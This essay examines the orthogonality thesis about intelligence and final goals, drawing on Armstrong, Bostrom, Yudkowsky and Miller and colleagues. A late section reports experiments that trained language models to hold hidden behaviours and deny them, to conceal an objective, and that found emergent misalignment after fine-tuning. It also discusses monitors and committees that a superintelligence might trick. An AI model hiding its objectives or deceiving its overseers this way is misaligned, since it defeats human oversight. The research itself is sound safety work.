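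According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI can handle any computable reward function, and it gets the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that averages performance over all computable tasks, giving simpler ones more weight. However, AIXI has no built-in goal and has to learn what earns rewards. To make it count sand, someone would have to reward it for each grain, and it would then count in order to get the reward. The measure also scores agents on how well they do whatever they are rewarded for, so a machine that cared only about sand and ignored all other rewards could score badly, however well it planned. Measuring such a machine's intelligence would require testing how well it achieves its own goal.

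*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents a version of AIXI that has a utility function instead of rewards. The designer can choose the function, which scores the whole history of the agent's actions and observations. An optimal policy is guaranteed to exist only if the function is continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future have little effect on the score.

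The paper also gives an example of a goal that breaks this condition. An agent scores only the first time it presses a button, and pressing at step t gives it 1 − 1/t. Waiting one more step before pressing always gives a higher score, but never pressing gives nothing, so there is no best policy. This is a mild exception to "more or less any", because an agent that presses at step 1,000 still gets 0.999.

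AIXI's designers can badly impair it by giving it the wrong starting beliefs, whereas changing its goal from one continuous utility function to another does not affect its ability to plan. This fits Yudkowsky's view that goals differ from arithmetic. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes a "dogmatic prior", a choice of initial weights that makes AIXI almost certain that it will never receive another reward if it departs from some fixed policy. If the policy is to sit still on the beach, AIXI may sit there forever and never discover that this belief is false. Researchers can reduce the problem by making the agent explore.

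The mathematics shows that, for each goal of the permitted kind, there is a rule for choosing the best action after any history. This refutes the claim that the mathematics of ideal planning favours one particular goal. But the rule exists only as a mathematical object, like a prime number too long for anyone to write down. *From AGI to ASI* stresses that neither AIXI nor the associated measure of intelligence is computable. No program could calculate all of AIXI's choices exactly, even with unlimited time and memory. Running AIXI exactly would require a machine that could do what no computer program can, and the formula does not show that such a machine is metaphysically possible.

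A simpler agent avoids this difficulty. Arbital mentions formulas for agents that are larger than their environments. Suppose, for example, that a world allows ten possible moves on each of twenty turns, which makes 10^20 possible plans. A huge computer outside that world could simulate every plan, count the paperclips at the end of each and choose the plan with the most. Programming it to count grains of sand instead would change its goal. Since a program can do all of this, the agent is metaphysically possible with either goal if some possible world contains a powerful enough computer.

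The planner can do this only because it stands outside the world it plans for. An agent inside its world would have to predict its own behaviour, and might be able to rewrite itself. Yudkowsky admits that the simplest formulas leave open whether self-reflection would push an agent towards a particular goal. He points to research on "tiling agents", which can build successors and trust them to keep the same goal. By early 2017 researchers had described fully reflective tiling agents whose utility function could be freely chosen. Their computing time was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the propositions they reasoned about. If a proposition of size n took 2^(2^n) steps, size 5 would take about four billion steps and size 10 about 10^308.

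In a comment on Yudkowsky's article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano asks whether an "arbitrarily powerful" agent could be an arbitrarily dumb search with arbitrarily large computing power. If so, the planner outside its world is an example, since it achieves its goal as well as anyone could. If intelligence requires making good use of limited resources, the planner isn't intelligent. Christiano considers the argument from unbounded agents the only robust one for the thesis, but notes that it does not show anything about efficiency. He finds even this argument "a bit dicey", and would not share Yudkowsky's 99% confidence even in a version of the thesis that ignores efficiency.

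### What a hidden connection would have to be like

A necessary connection between intelligence and goals could not apply to every agent that achieves its goals well, because the planner outside its world would be a counterexample. It could apply only to narrower groups, such as agents that think efficiently, agents that live in the world they act on, or agents that understand things in some sense beyond planning. It would also have to be hard to detect, since a superintelligence whose goal is to count grains of sand does not seem contradictory.

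The main candidate is universalist moral internalism, Yudkowsky's name for the view that any mind that understands what is right must be motivated to do it. On this view, a superintelligence that understood what is right could not care only about sand. Philosophers more often defend a different kind of internalism, on which someone who sincerely judges an action to be right is motivated to some degree to do it. As a commenter on the Arbital article points out, this is compatible with the thesis. A sand-counter might never make moral judgements of its own, even if it could predict everyone else's.

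The universalist view rules out the sand-counter only if there are moral truths, high intelligence brings an understanding of them, and the resulting motivation is strong enough to override the machine's other goals. Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully comprehends them, because an agent might reason perfectly about means and ends but lack a faculty needed to comprehend these facts. Even if moral beliefs can motivate without desires, which Bostrom does not deny, the agent might have desires strong enough to outweigh this motivation.

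A critic could reply that understanding is a single general ability, so a mind that mastered physics and human psychology could not fail to understand morality. Yudkowsky answers by imagining a paperclip maximizer that predicts with extreme accuracy what people will say and think about right and wrong. An internalist can insist that this machine does not truly understand morality. But if it can predict, plan and build without true understanding, it is no less dangerous, as with fool's intelligence. The moral connection would protect people only if a mind indifferent to morality were also worse at some practical task, such as engineering or prediction, and universalist moral internalism alone does not imply that.

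Bostrom's replies undermine one argument for a necessary connection but do not prove that none exists. Something may be impossible for a reason we have not found. For a planner with unlimited computing power that stands outside its world, the designs show directly that its goal can be chosen freely. For agents that must think efficiently in the world they act on, the evidence is mostly that nobody has found a connection. Yudkowsky, for example, writes that there is "no hint" from research on tiling agents that the thesis is false. Christiano, who does suggest some possible connections, writes that he would not be especially confident in the thesis even if he could think of none.

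The more likely a search was to succeed, the more weight its failure deserves. If Bostrom's short definition of intelligence contained a contradiction, someone would probably have found it by now. A theorem about efficient minds could take much longer to find. Mathematicians took more than a century to solve the four-colour problem, although it can be stated in one sentence.

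## What the laws of nature and the environment allow

Mathematicians can write down an ideal planner that accepts any goal, but no such planner could run in our universe. Something is physically possible, or "nomologically possible" to philosophers, if the actual laws of nature allow it, whether or not anyone knows how to make it. A pocket calculator was physically possible in the Bronze Age, although nobody then could have made one. On this reading, the orthogonality thesis claims that the actual laws of nature allow a superintelligence that wants only to count sand.

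This is harder to establish than the existence of a formula, because a real agent has finite memory, time and energy. In a world with ten moves on each of twenty turns, there are 10^20 possible plans, and a machine that checked a billion billion plans a second could get through them in 100 seconds. With forty turns there would be 10^40 plans, and the same machine would need more than 20,000 times the age of the universe. A real agent that plans this far ahead must leave almost every plan unexamined and rely on shortcuts, such as rules of thumb and rough guesses. The formulas work with any goal, but the shortcuts may not. Armstrong therefore looks for an argument about agents that "could actually exist in our world".

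### The unlimited designer

His argument is a thought experiment with four steps:

1. Imagine an agent with unlimited resources and some goal G, such as counting sand.
2. Give it the task of designing and training an AI that could run in our world and would achieve G.
3. The unlimited agent uses its vast intelligence to produce the limited agent that is most effective at achieving G.
4. This limited agent is highly intelligent and has goal G, so an agent of that kind can exist in our world.

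The argument holds even though the designer is impossible, because its conclusion concerns only the design, and a design's soundness doesn't depend on who produced it.

The third step is the weak point, because even an unlimited designer can find only designs that are possible. If someone asked it for a perpetual motion machine, it could examine every arrangement of wheels and magnets and find nothing better than a flywheel that spins for a long time. Similarly, its best sand-counter might be a mediocre planner if limited minds could not combine good planning with a desire to count sand. Whether the designer succeeds therefore depends on what limited agents can be like, which is the original question. The argument does show that if no efficient sand-counter can exist, the reason must lie in the physics or mathematics of limited minds, not in a lack of skill or patience.

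The first step also needs qualification, because AIXI maximizes only its reward. A designer like AIXI would want an agent that secured the reward, even if no one counted any sand. Armstrong accepted this point when a commenter raised it on his 2012 draft. His published paper also describes a designer that is a supercomputer outside the universe and could care about the sand itself.

### Seven claims or one

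Armstrong extends the thought experiment to other ways of producing an AI. He argues that anyone who denies the thesis must believe seven claims about some goal G. The table lists these claims, with counting sand as G.

| Subject | What the denier must accept | Does it follow from the first claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | No efficient real-world algorithm can have this goal. | This is the first claim. |
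| Unlimited designer | A being with this goal and limitless time, resources and intelligence would fail to design such an algorithm. | Yes, because nobody can design what cannot exist. |
| Human designers | A highly motivated human society would fail too, even with a million years, huge resources and great knowledge of AI. | Yes, for the same reason. |
| Motivated society | A rich human society that was determined to count the sand could not do it. | Only if the society itself counts as an algorithm with this goal. |
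| Alien societies | No alien society could do it either. | Only on the same condition. |
| Training | No pattern of reinforcement learning (training by reward) could give a highly efficient intelligence this goal. | Yes. |
| Evolution | No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce a highly efficient intelligence with this goal. | Yes. |

Armstrong writes that the later claims all derive from the first and merely illustrate how strong it is, so the seven claims are not separate reasons to believe the thesis. A reader who gave each claim a 10% chance and multiplied the chances together would get one in ten million. But if the other six follow from the first, the chance that all seven are true is 10%.

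The list helps check consistency, because a claim cannot be more probable than anything that follows from it. A reader who is 30% confident that no efficient sand-counter can exist, but only 5% confident that a human society would fail to design one in a million years, must lower the first figure or raise the second.

Another commenter on the draft thought that the extra conditions added no strength. Perhaps most goals are inconsistent in the way that the wish to be stupid is, but less obviously. In that case, nobody could design or train an efficient agent with such a goal, and a person who already believes this can accept the rest of the list without changing their view. In the draft, Armstrong wrote that people could assume the thesis was established for theoretical agents until someone produced such a goal, with strong arguments that it met the conditions. The published paper omits that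 sentence, which overstated the case for the thesis. The list shows how much a denial involves but doesn't show that the denial is false.

Someone who believes the thesis can also easily accept some of the claims. Evolved values tend to serve survival. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, for example, describes pain and bitter tastes as signals of possible injury and poison. Animals that spent their days counting grains of sand would leave few descendants, so natural selection may never produce an intelligent species that wants only to do this, although a breeder who let only the best counters reproduce might. Either way, it could still be possible for an engineer to build an intelligent agent with that goal.

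### A society that counts sand

Armstrong singles out the claim about a motivated human society, which he thinks conflicts with everything we know about human nature. It is also the easiest claim to compare with experience. A rich society determined to count the sand on Boracay could surely do it. It could train surveyors and build counting machines, and its members would still remember to harvest food, as Arbital points out about a society that makes paperclips. The example shows that a real intelligence with finite resources can plan well for a pointless end.

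It is less clear that the society would have the goal in the required sense. In a footnote, Armstrong allows the motivation to be a threat, in which a truthful and powerful being demands an algorithm with goal G and promises great goods for success and destruction for failure. The being adds that nobody will ever use the algorithm, so there are no moral objections to designing it. The threat is enough to motivate human designers, who only have to build something that has the goal, but it does not give the goal to a society that is itself supposed to be the agent. People who count sand to avoid destruction have survival as their final goal, and they would presumably stop counting when the threat ended.

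A society would have the count as its final goal only if it valued the count for its own sake and raised its children to do the same. The commenter who saw no added strength in the list thought this example counted against Armstrong, because human societies would accept very few goals in the long term. Even if a society devoted to sand existed, it would be evidence only about the level of intelligence that large groups of people can reach. The example is therefore good evidence that strange goals are tractable for real agents, but much weaker evidence that a superintelligence could have one as its final goal.

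### Possible but unstable agents

The same commenter proposed a more modest denial of the thesis, on which efficient agents with strange goals may be possible but their goals are unstable, so that even a slight drift in their values would soon lead them to the "right" goals. Physics similarly allows a pencil to balance on its point, but nobody expects to find one that does. On this view, a careful designer who prevented all drift could build a lasting sand-counter, but evolution and ordinary training would never produce one. An AI with terrible goals would therefore come only from a deliberate attempt to make one, never from a programming error.

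This denial is compatible with Armstrong's restricted thesis, which concerns only whether such agents can exist. The denial would still be very reassuring if true, but for that, agents would have to fail to correct the drift, and the drift would have to lead them all to the same goals.

Agents have a reason to correct it, because they judge any new goal by the one they already have, as Gandhi does when he refuses the pill. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) recalls that the evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a superintelligent paperclip maximizer could not see beyond its narrow goal and switch to a worthier one. Häggström replied that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximizer, because its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier by some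 deeper standard.

Armstrong makes a similar point about designers, who would use every trick they knew to stop an AI's goals from drifting away from their own. In his published paper, though not in the draft, he adds that anyone who expects superintelligences to converge on a few goals must believe that an agent could not preserve its goal while improving its own intelligence.

These arguments apply to changes that someone notices. Unnoticed copying errors could still alter an agent's goal, but they might do so in no particular direction. Anyone who expects the errors to lead to the right goals needs to explain why they would.

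### Every environment or some environment

An agent might also deliberately give up its goal because of the other agents around it. Miller and colleagues therefore treat the environment as a separate variable. The every-environment version of the thesis holds that more or less any intelligence level and final goal are compatible in any environment. The some-environment version holds that more or less any such pair is compatible in at least one environment. If a superintelligence could have the final goal of counting sand while alone on Boracay, that pair would satisfy the some-environment version. The every-environment version also requires the pair to be compatible when the agent has powerful rivals.

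"Compatible" here has to mean that the combination of intelligence and goal can last. If the combination only had to exist for a moment, a highly intelligent agent that counts grains of sand would be compatible with an environment containing any number of rivals.

Miller and colleagues argue that an AI should change its goal if and only if it expects the change to serve its old goal better. This will probably happen only if the AI cares how others treat it and they can at least partly observe its goals. A referee objected that it could never happen, because an AI whose goal is to count sand could adopt whatever behaviour gets the most sand counted and keep its goal. Miller and colleagues replied with the example of a villain who holds a gun to your head and has a scanner that can read your goals. He will shoot you and destroy everything you value unless you change your goals. No behaviour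 satisfies him while your goals stay the same, so the best plan includes changing them.

Häggström gives a version with paperclips. A more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures a paperclip maximizer and reads its goal in its source code. It orders the captive to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems instead. If the captive refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the captive obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, the size of Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise. The captive rewrites its goal because it works out that doing so will lead to more paperclips.

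### Dividing $100

An agent can also gain by changing its goal when nobody threatens it. In an example from Miller and colleagues, two agents have to divide $100, and both get nothing if they can't agree. Suppose one is a sand-counter that can get a million grains counted for each dollar, the other wants only money, and they would normally settle on $50 each. The sand-counter could announce that it will refuse anything below $80, but the other agent has no reason to believe it, because an agent that cares only about sand would accept a final offer of $20 and have 20 million grains counted.

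Now suppose the sand-counter rewrites its goal so that accepting less than $80 is as bad as losing a billion grains, and lets the other agent inspect its code. The other agent can now have $20 or nothing, so it accepts the $20. The sand-counter gets 80 million grains counted instead of 50 million, so the change was worth making by the standard of its old goal.

The trick fails if both agents use it, because they then demand $160 between them and get nothing. Let q be the probability that the other agent has already committed itself to demanding $80. A sand-counter that makes the change gets $80 with probability 1 − q, and otherwise nothing. If it keeps its old goal, it gets $50 with probability 1 − q, and otherwise accepts the remaining $20. The change pays if

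80(1 − q) > 50(1 − q) + 20q,

which is true when q is less than 0.6. At exactly 0.6, both choices are worth $32 on average.

A sand-counter of modest intelligence might never think of the trick, whereas a very intelligent one would recognize when it was useful. An agent's goal depends on its intelligence in these environments, so Miller and colleagues regard such cases as counterexamples to the version of the thesis that covers every environment.

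They expect the effect to grow with competition. An AI that faces a few powerful agents will probably change its goal somewhat. The extreme case is an environment where many AIs with the same technology compete for scarce resources without coordinating, and a slight disadvantage is fatal. Let p be the share of its concern that an AI devotes to being the kind of agent others treat well, leaving 1 − p for sand. If a higher p brings more resources, an AI with p = 0.50 loses to one with p = 0.51, which loses to one with p = 0.52, and the survivors end up with p close to 1.

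Miller and colleagues stress that convergence on one goal is only a possibility. The best goal may depend on the others' goals, as in the division of $100, where demanding $80 is profitable only while enough others do not. The AIs might also agree to limit p, and cheating is easier to detect if they can see each other's goals.

### Where the changes lead

Changes of this kind can take an agent a long way from its original goal, even if it has a good reason for each one. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer that form an alliance. To make it binding, each rewrites its goal to weight paperclips and thumbtacks equally, and both expect to gain. They then meet a third AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose that war would leave 40 of each, which their shared goal scores as 40, while submission would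 leave no paperclips and 200 thumbtacks, which the shared goal scores as 100. They submit, and the former paperclip maximizer now works to rid the universe of paperclips.

The agent could have included a rule, when it first changed its goal, against any later change that would be bad for paperclips. But its allies would then trust it less, because a rule that protects its old goal might also make it easier for the agent to drop theirs. This change of goals needs no error, unlike the drift that the commenter on Armstrong's draft imagined. Its direction depends on whom the agent meets, and nothing in it leads towards the right goals.

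One referee pointed out that if agents make alliances by averaging their goals, the total concern for each goal may stay roughly the same, because one AI cares less about paperclips while another comes to care more. An AI that began with a pointless goal would then bring that goal into every later bargain. The referee worried that readers would cite the paper against arguments for AI risk, and the abstract now includes a sentence denying that the paper weakens those arguments. In the paper's opening story, the paperclip maximizer ends up giving paperclips only a small percentage of its concern, but the resources it spends on them could still have given trillions of people long and happy lives.

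### Changing a goal or only a policy

The same referee questioned whether agents would need to change their goals, suggesting that they would probably rather adopt an updateless decision theory, which could undermine the whole argument. A decision theory is the rule by which an agent chooses actions, given its beliefs and goals. An agent with an updateless decision theory follows, roughly, the policy that it would have been best to adopt in advance. An updateless sand-counter could refuse $20 because agents known to refuse low offers get better ones, and it would still care only about sand. The authors chose not to discuss this objection. Häggström notes that his own example works if the captive uses either of the two classical decision theories, but seemingly not if it uses functional decision theory, a newer and controversial rule designed partly to make agents immune to blackmail.

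Two exceptions that Bostrom listed in 2012 help show how far this objection applies. Under "social signaling", an agent that others can read may adopt the final goal of honouring its commitments so that partners will trust it with deals. Under "social preferences", other agents care what its goals are, and it changes them to satisfy or frustrate those agents. In the signalling case, a better decision theory could make the goal change unnecessary, because the partners want reliable behaviour and a policy can provide it. This would not work when others care about the goal itself. Häggström's captor wants an ally that values ecosystems, and a paperclip maximizer cannot become one by adopting a policy, so the captive must either change its goal or refuse.

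Bostrom lists both cases as exceptions to the tendency of agents to protect their final goals, not to the orthogonality thesis. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) similarly treats an agent that changes its goals to honour contracts as an exception to goal preservation. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their cases could count against either idea, but choose the orthogonality thesis because the decision to change usually depends on the agent's intelligence. Bostrom's classification fits his own wording better, because saying that a level of intelligence "could in principle be combined" with a goal does not imply that the agent will keep that goal.

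The every-environment version therefore fails if compatibility has to last, at least for agents that can rewrite their goals and whose rivals care what those goals are. The some-environment version survives, as Miller and colleagues say. The environment need not be empty, since a sand-counter might keep its goal among rivals if they could not read that goal or if the sand-counter could not rewrite itself. If the laws of nature allow the environment in question, the some-environment version is the claim that the combination is physically possible.

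The presence of rivals also reveals a gap in Armstrong's thought experiment, in which an unlimited designer looks for the limited agent that will get the most sand counted in our world. If our world contains rivals that can read an agent's goals, the best agent for the job might be one that cares about its promises and its allies' projects, and only partly about sand. The designer would then have served its own goal without producing an agent that wants only to count sand. To get an agent with that single goal, Armstrong has to require that it have the same goal as the designer, as he does in his list of claims. It would get less sand counted than the agent that compromised, but it could still be a formidable planner, which is all that physical possibility requires.

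## Whether people could build an AI with any goal they chose

The laws of nature may allow an AI that nobody could ever build, such as a superintelligence that counts grains of sand. Practical orthogonality is therefore a separate claim, that people able to build highly intelligent AI could build it with more or less any goal. Armstrong says that if people could construct such AIs at all, there would be "extremely little constraint" on their final goals, apart from his usual exceptions for goals that are too complex or that refer to the agent's own intelligence.

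The claim is conditional on people being able to build a superintelligence, so it would still hold if nobody ever managed to build one. It would be false if people learned to build superintelligences but every one of them had the same goal. Armstrong argues for the claim first for human-level AI, meaning an AI that does any task at least as well as an average person, and then for superintelligence. He accepts that his arguments make the claim more likely but don't prove it.

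Building an AI with some strange goal is easier than building one with a goal chosen in advance. A team might be able to produce AIs with thousands of different goals and still have no control over which goal each one has. Armstrong's arguments mostly concern the range of goals an AI could have, and some of them have little bearing on whether its builders could choose the goal.

### Human-level minds with strange goals

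Builders could most easily choose the goal of an AI with a separate utility function, because they could replace that function without affecting the AI's planning. Armstrong calls the thesis trivially true for such designs, but sets them aside because neural networks and human beings, among others, do not work this way. Today's most capable AIs are neural networks. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted in training, and they have no line of code where an engineer could type in a new goal.

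Armstrong therefore looks for goals that builders could give an AI by other means, starting with human ones. He argues that if any person has ever had a goal, people who can build AI could build a human-level AI with the same goal. The clearest case is whole brain emulation, a digital copy of a particular person's mind. Human motives vary enormously, and his examples include saints, serial killers and "instinctive accountants".

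This works well for emulations, but people could be able to build some kind of AI without being able to copy brains. Engineers might train human-level neural networks long before anyone could scan a brain in enough detail, and those networks might not take on every human motive. Also, someone who loves counting things usually wants food and company too, so a copy of that person would be less single-minded than Bostrom's sand-counter. Armstrong suggests modifying the copies, for example by rewarding a copy of a saint for ever more saintly behaviour, or by taking a copy of a charity worker obsessed with saving distant lives and making it obsessed with paperclips instead. He admits that the second idea is more speculative. It would work only if an engineer could find and edit the worker's motive, which nearly assumes a separate utility function again.

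Another method turns instrumental goals into final ones. People pursue a far wider variety of things as means than as ends, and someone with a gun to their head will work hard at almost any task without becoming less intelligent. Armstrong proposes combining the gunman and the victim in a single AI. The victim is a human-level intelligence that values its own survival above all else, and the gunman is a simple monitor that measures progress on the task and punishes or erases the victim if there is too little. To make an AI that counts grains of sand, the builders would connect the monitor to a tally of the grains.

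As a whole, this AI passes Armstrong's rough test for having a goal, because it tends to end up with counted sand wherever it starts. But its intelligent part cares only about survival, and faking the tally or disabling the monitor would serve that just as well. Armstrong thinks a humanlike victim would soon adopt the gunman's goal, as some hostages come to side with their captors, and the AI would then no longer need the monitor, though a mind less like ours might never adopt it. The method also works only for goals that a simple monitor can measure, which probably include counting grains but not running a hospital fairly.

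Armstrong's remaining methods alter or combine agents that already exist:

- Builders could add random errors to an AI and then use evolution to restore its lost intelligence, which would probably undo only some of the change in its goals.
- They could make an "anti-agent" that wants only to thwart some other agent, even one that is dead.
- They could merge several AIs into one that negotiates a joint objective.

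Random errors widen the range of goals an AI could end up with, but they don't give anyone control over the result. Merging only blends goals that the builders can already produce.

Armstrong concludes that these methods could "nearly certainly" produce a human-level AI with any goal people can understand. That is too confident, because most of the methods need more than the ability to build AI, such as a way to copy brains or a reliable measure of success. Still, the methods make it hard to believe that human-level AIs could have only a handful of goals.

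### Convergence and incompleteness

Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable when it comes to superintelligence. People would probably create a superintelligence through a process such as an AI repeatedly improving itself, which might lead to only some of the goals that are possible in theory. He distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail. The convergence thesis holds that all superintelligences designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals, narrower than the present range of human motives. Unlike the instrumental convergence thesis, it concerns final goals. The incompleteness thesis holds only that no superintelligence designed by humans could have goals in certain large categories.

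Armstrong's case against convergence builds on his point that designers will do all they can to stop an AI's goals from drifting away from their own. The convergence thesis implies that, for the vast majority of goals, these designers fail even when they see the problem coming. Armstrong breaks this into five claims that a believer in convergence must accept, but each follows either from his earlier arguments or from the claim that every attempt fails. The believer therefore has to defend only one surprising claim, the very surprising one that every attempt fails.

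Armstrong adds that the difficulty of giving an AI a chosen goal is not evidence that AIs' goals would converge, since accidents and faulty code might just as well widen the range of goals.

He says that his argument also works against incompleteness, but "in a weaker fashion", because it is more plausible that some types of goal are out of reach. The two theses also require different evidence to refute. Convergence is a claim about every superintelligence people could design, so it would be false if builders could make one that counts sand, another that proves theorems and thousands more with equally unrelated goals. Incompleteness could still be true, because it is possible that none of them would care about people's welfare. To refute incompleteness, someone would have to show that builders can reach every large category of goals.

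According to Arbital, Christiano gives significant probability, though not his highest, to the idea that only some tractable goals can remain stable in a powerful AI with limited resources. An AI that keeps retraining its own parts needs some way to check whether each part is doing its job. Checking a sensor reading is easy, but checking whether people are flourishing is not, so perhaps only goals about sensory data can survive the retraining. If there were no way to check for flourishing, people could not build such an AI to pursue it stably, however determined they were. In his comments on the article, Christiano says that if orthogonality fails, he expects it to fail for human values sooner than for paperclips.

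### The oracle argument

Armstrong's most direct argument about superintelligence starts with an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers people's questions about the world, such as what would happen if they adopted a certain policy. If people could build one, they could connect it to a human-level AI whose goal is to count sand. The human-level AI would think of several plans, ask the oracle how many grains would be counted under each, and carry out the best. Together, the two systems would amount to a superintelligence with the same goal.

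Armstrong argues that anyone who rejects the thesis must believe that oracles are impossible. He finds this hard to accept, since every superintelligence has to predict the consequences of its own actions. Convergence would mean that only AIs with certain goals could have this skill, and that an AI would lose it if its goals changed.

The argument has some gaps. If the human-level AI has to think of the plans itself, the pair can do no better than the best plan it thinks of. It could ask the oracle for the best possible plan, but then the oracle would do the planning, and a critic could doubt that people can get this skill from a superintelligence with other goals. Even if a superintelligence can predict the results of any plan, its builders may be unable to separate that ability from the rest of its mind and use it for someone else's goals.

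The human-level AI must also be able to express its goal as a question. This is easy for a count of grains, but much harder for a goal such as people's welfare, where a slightly wrong question could lead to a terrible plan. Oracles might therefore be possible even if people could not build AIs with some large category of goals, so Armstrong goes too far when he says that Oracles would be impossible if the thesis were false. The argument is strong evidence against convergence but only weak evidence against incompleteness.

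Armstrong also proposes having a committee of human-level AIs check everything a superintelligence does, to ensure it serves the chosen goal. He acknowledges that this would fail if the superintelligence were so far beyond human level that it could trick or seduce any such committee. Another idea is to promise a benevolent superintelligence a large reward for a day's work on some other goal, switch it off at the end of the day, and start again with a fresh copy. Armstrong says that whether tricks like this one work would depend on the details of the AI.

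### Three questions about methods

Armstrong asks which goals builders could give an AI by any means. Yudkowsky's article adds three refinements about the methods people could feasibly use. Here, an AI is "aligned" if its goals agree with what people value.

| Refinement | What it claims | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation dependence | Feasible methods are varied enough to produce both aligned and misaligned AI. | Every feasible method produces aligned AI, or none does. |
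| Value loadability | At least one feasible method lets its users give an advanced AI any goal. | Every feasible method leaves out some goals, for example those that sensors can't measure. |
| Pragmatic inevitability | There is some goal that AIs end up pursuing under almost all feasible methods. | Different methods lead to different goals, with none common to nearly all. |

Value loadability implies implementation dependence if people can describe an aligned goal, because users could then load either that goal or a bad one. But implementation dependence doesn't imply value loadability. For example, if one method always produced kind machines and another always produced machines that count grains of sand, the choice of method would matter greatly, but nobody could make a machine whose goal was to calculate pi. The incompleteness thesis threatens value loadability, while the convergence thesis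 is closer to pragmatic inevitability.

Yudkowsky considers implementation dependence the core of the policy argument that people need to solve the alignment problem and can. If every method produced benevolent AI, there would be no problem to solve, and if none did, there would be no solution. He adds that implementation dependence undermines stories in which AIs turn out to want something in particular, such as survival. Strictly speaking, implementation dependence is compatible with pragmatic inevitability. Both would be true if, out of 100 methods, 98 led to an AI that wanted only to survive, one to an aligned AI and one to an AI that wanted to count sand.

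His definition of pragmatic inevitability also allows AIs to have other goals besides the shared one, and requires only that they behave as if they were pursuing it. The tendency of most agents to gather resources might therefore be enough to satisfy the definition. Pragmatic inevitability threatens the orthogonality thesis only if the shared goal is a final one.

### Giving a model a chosen disposition

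Researchers can now test such claims on large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text. It is disputed whether these models have final goals, so the experiments measure the models' behavior, including the text they produce. Many of the experiments use fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, and trained each into copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They trained some copies on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which an AI called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. They then trained each model not to admit to its behaviour, using one of two methods, which made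 56 models in all. Every model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

The results suggest that people can choose from a wide range of dispositions. However, the models were playing a role, because the researchers told them in every test that they were PRISM-4. The training also doesn't always work equally well. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened smaller AuditBench models, built on Qwen3-14B, for how clearly they showed their behaviours, and used only the seven that passed.

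*Diff Mining* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Marks and colleagues gave a model 52 false beliefs about reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate. The team then trained the model to hide these beliefs and challenged other researchers to discover its hidden objective. The experiment shows that people can pick an odd objective and train a model both to adopt it and to hide it.

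The most precisely specified disposition comes from Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They wanted models to be averse to risk to a particular degree, on the theory that a misaligned but cautious AI would sooner accept payment for cooperating than gamble on a rebellion. Their target was the utility function

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x),

where x is an amount in dollars. Consider a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing. The average of e^(−0.01x) is 0.5 × 0.368 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.684, and the sure amount with the same value is −100 × ln(0.684), or about $38. An agent with this function should take the coin flip over a sure $37 but refuse it for a sure $39.

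Dhoot and colleagues described this character in a short text, called a constitution, which they gave to a copy of each model. They then trained the original model to respond as the copy did, until it no longer needed the text. All four models could play the character when given the constitution. After training, two Gemma models from Google behaved almost like the copies that had the constitution, but two Qwen models from Alibaba improved much less on the main tests. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious and turned down favourable bets that were close to the threshold. All four developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which nobody had asked for. Training a model towards a goal written as an exact formula can therefore still produce errors and side effects that depend on the model.

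### Dispositions that nobody chose

Training can also produce dispositions that its designers did not intend. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on code with security flaws. They called this emergent misalignment. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. In each field, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers to 6,000 questions, then tested it on 44 prompts, most of them unrelated to the training. A model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Models trained on correct advice did not become misaligned.

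The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers. Reinforcement learning only scores a model's answers, so o3-mini was given no examples of malicious behaviour to copy in this training. The researchers suggest that the model already contained a representation of a malicious character, which the training activated. Inside GPT-4o, they found a component of the network's activity that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

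*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a different explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes the alignment a model already has. Wang and colleagues found evidence against the simplest version of this when they repeated the bad-advice training on a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. This version was not broadly misaligned beforehand, but it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did after the same training.

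This evidence supports implementation dependence for current models, since the same model became malicious or stayed harmless depending on whether it was trained on bad or good advice. It also includes a small case of convergence, because bad advice in fields as different as law and car repair produced much the same character. This isn't pragmatic inevitability, because training on correct advice doesn't produce that character and the change is easy to undo. About 200 harmless examples were enough to reverse it in a model trained on insecure code. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reviews later work, including an experiment in which data as innocent as outdated bird names shifted a model's apparent identity. It also mentions an objection from Minder and colleagues, who argue that training on such narrow data is an unrealistic stand-in for ordinary training.

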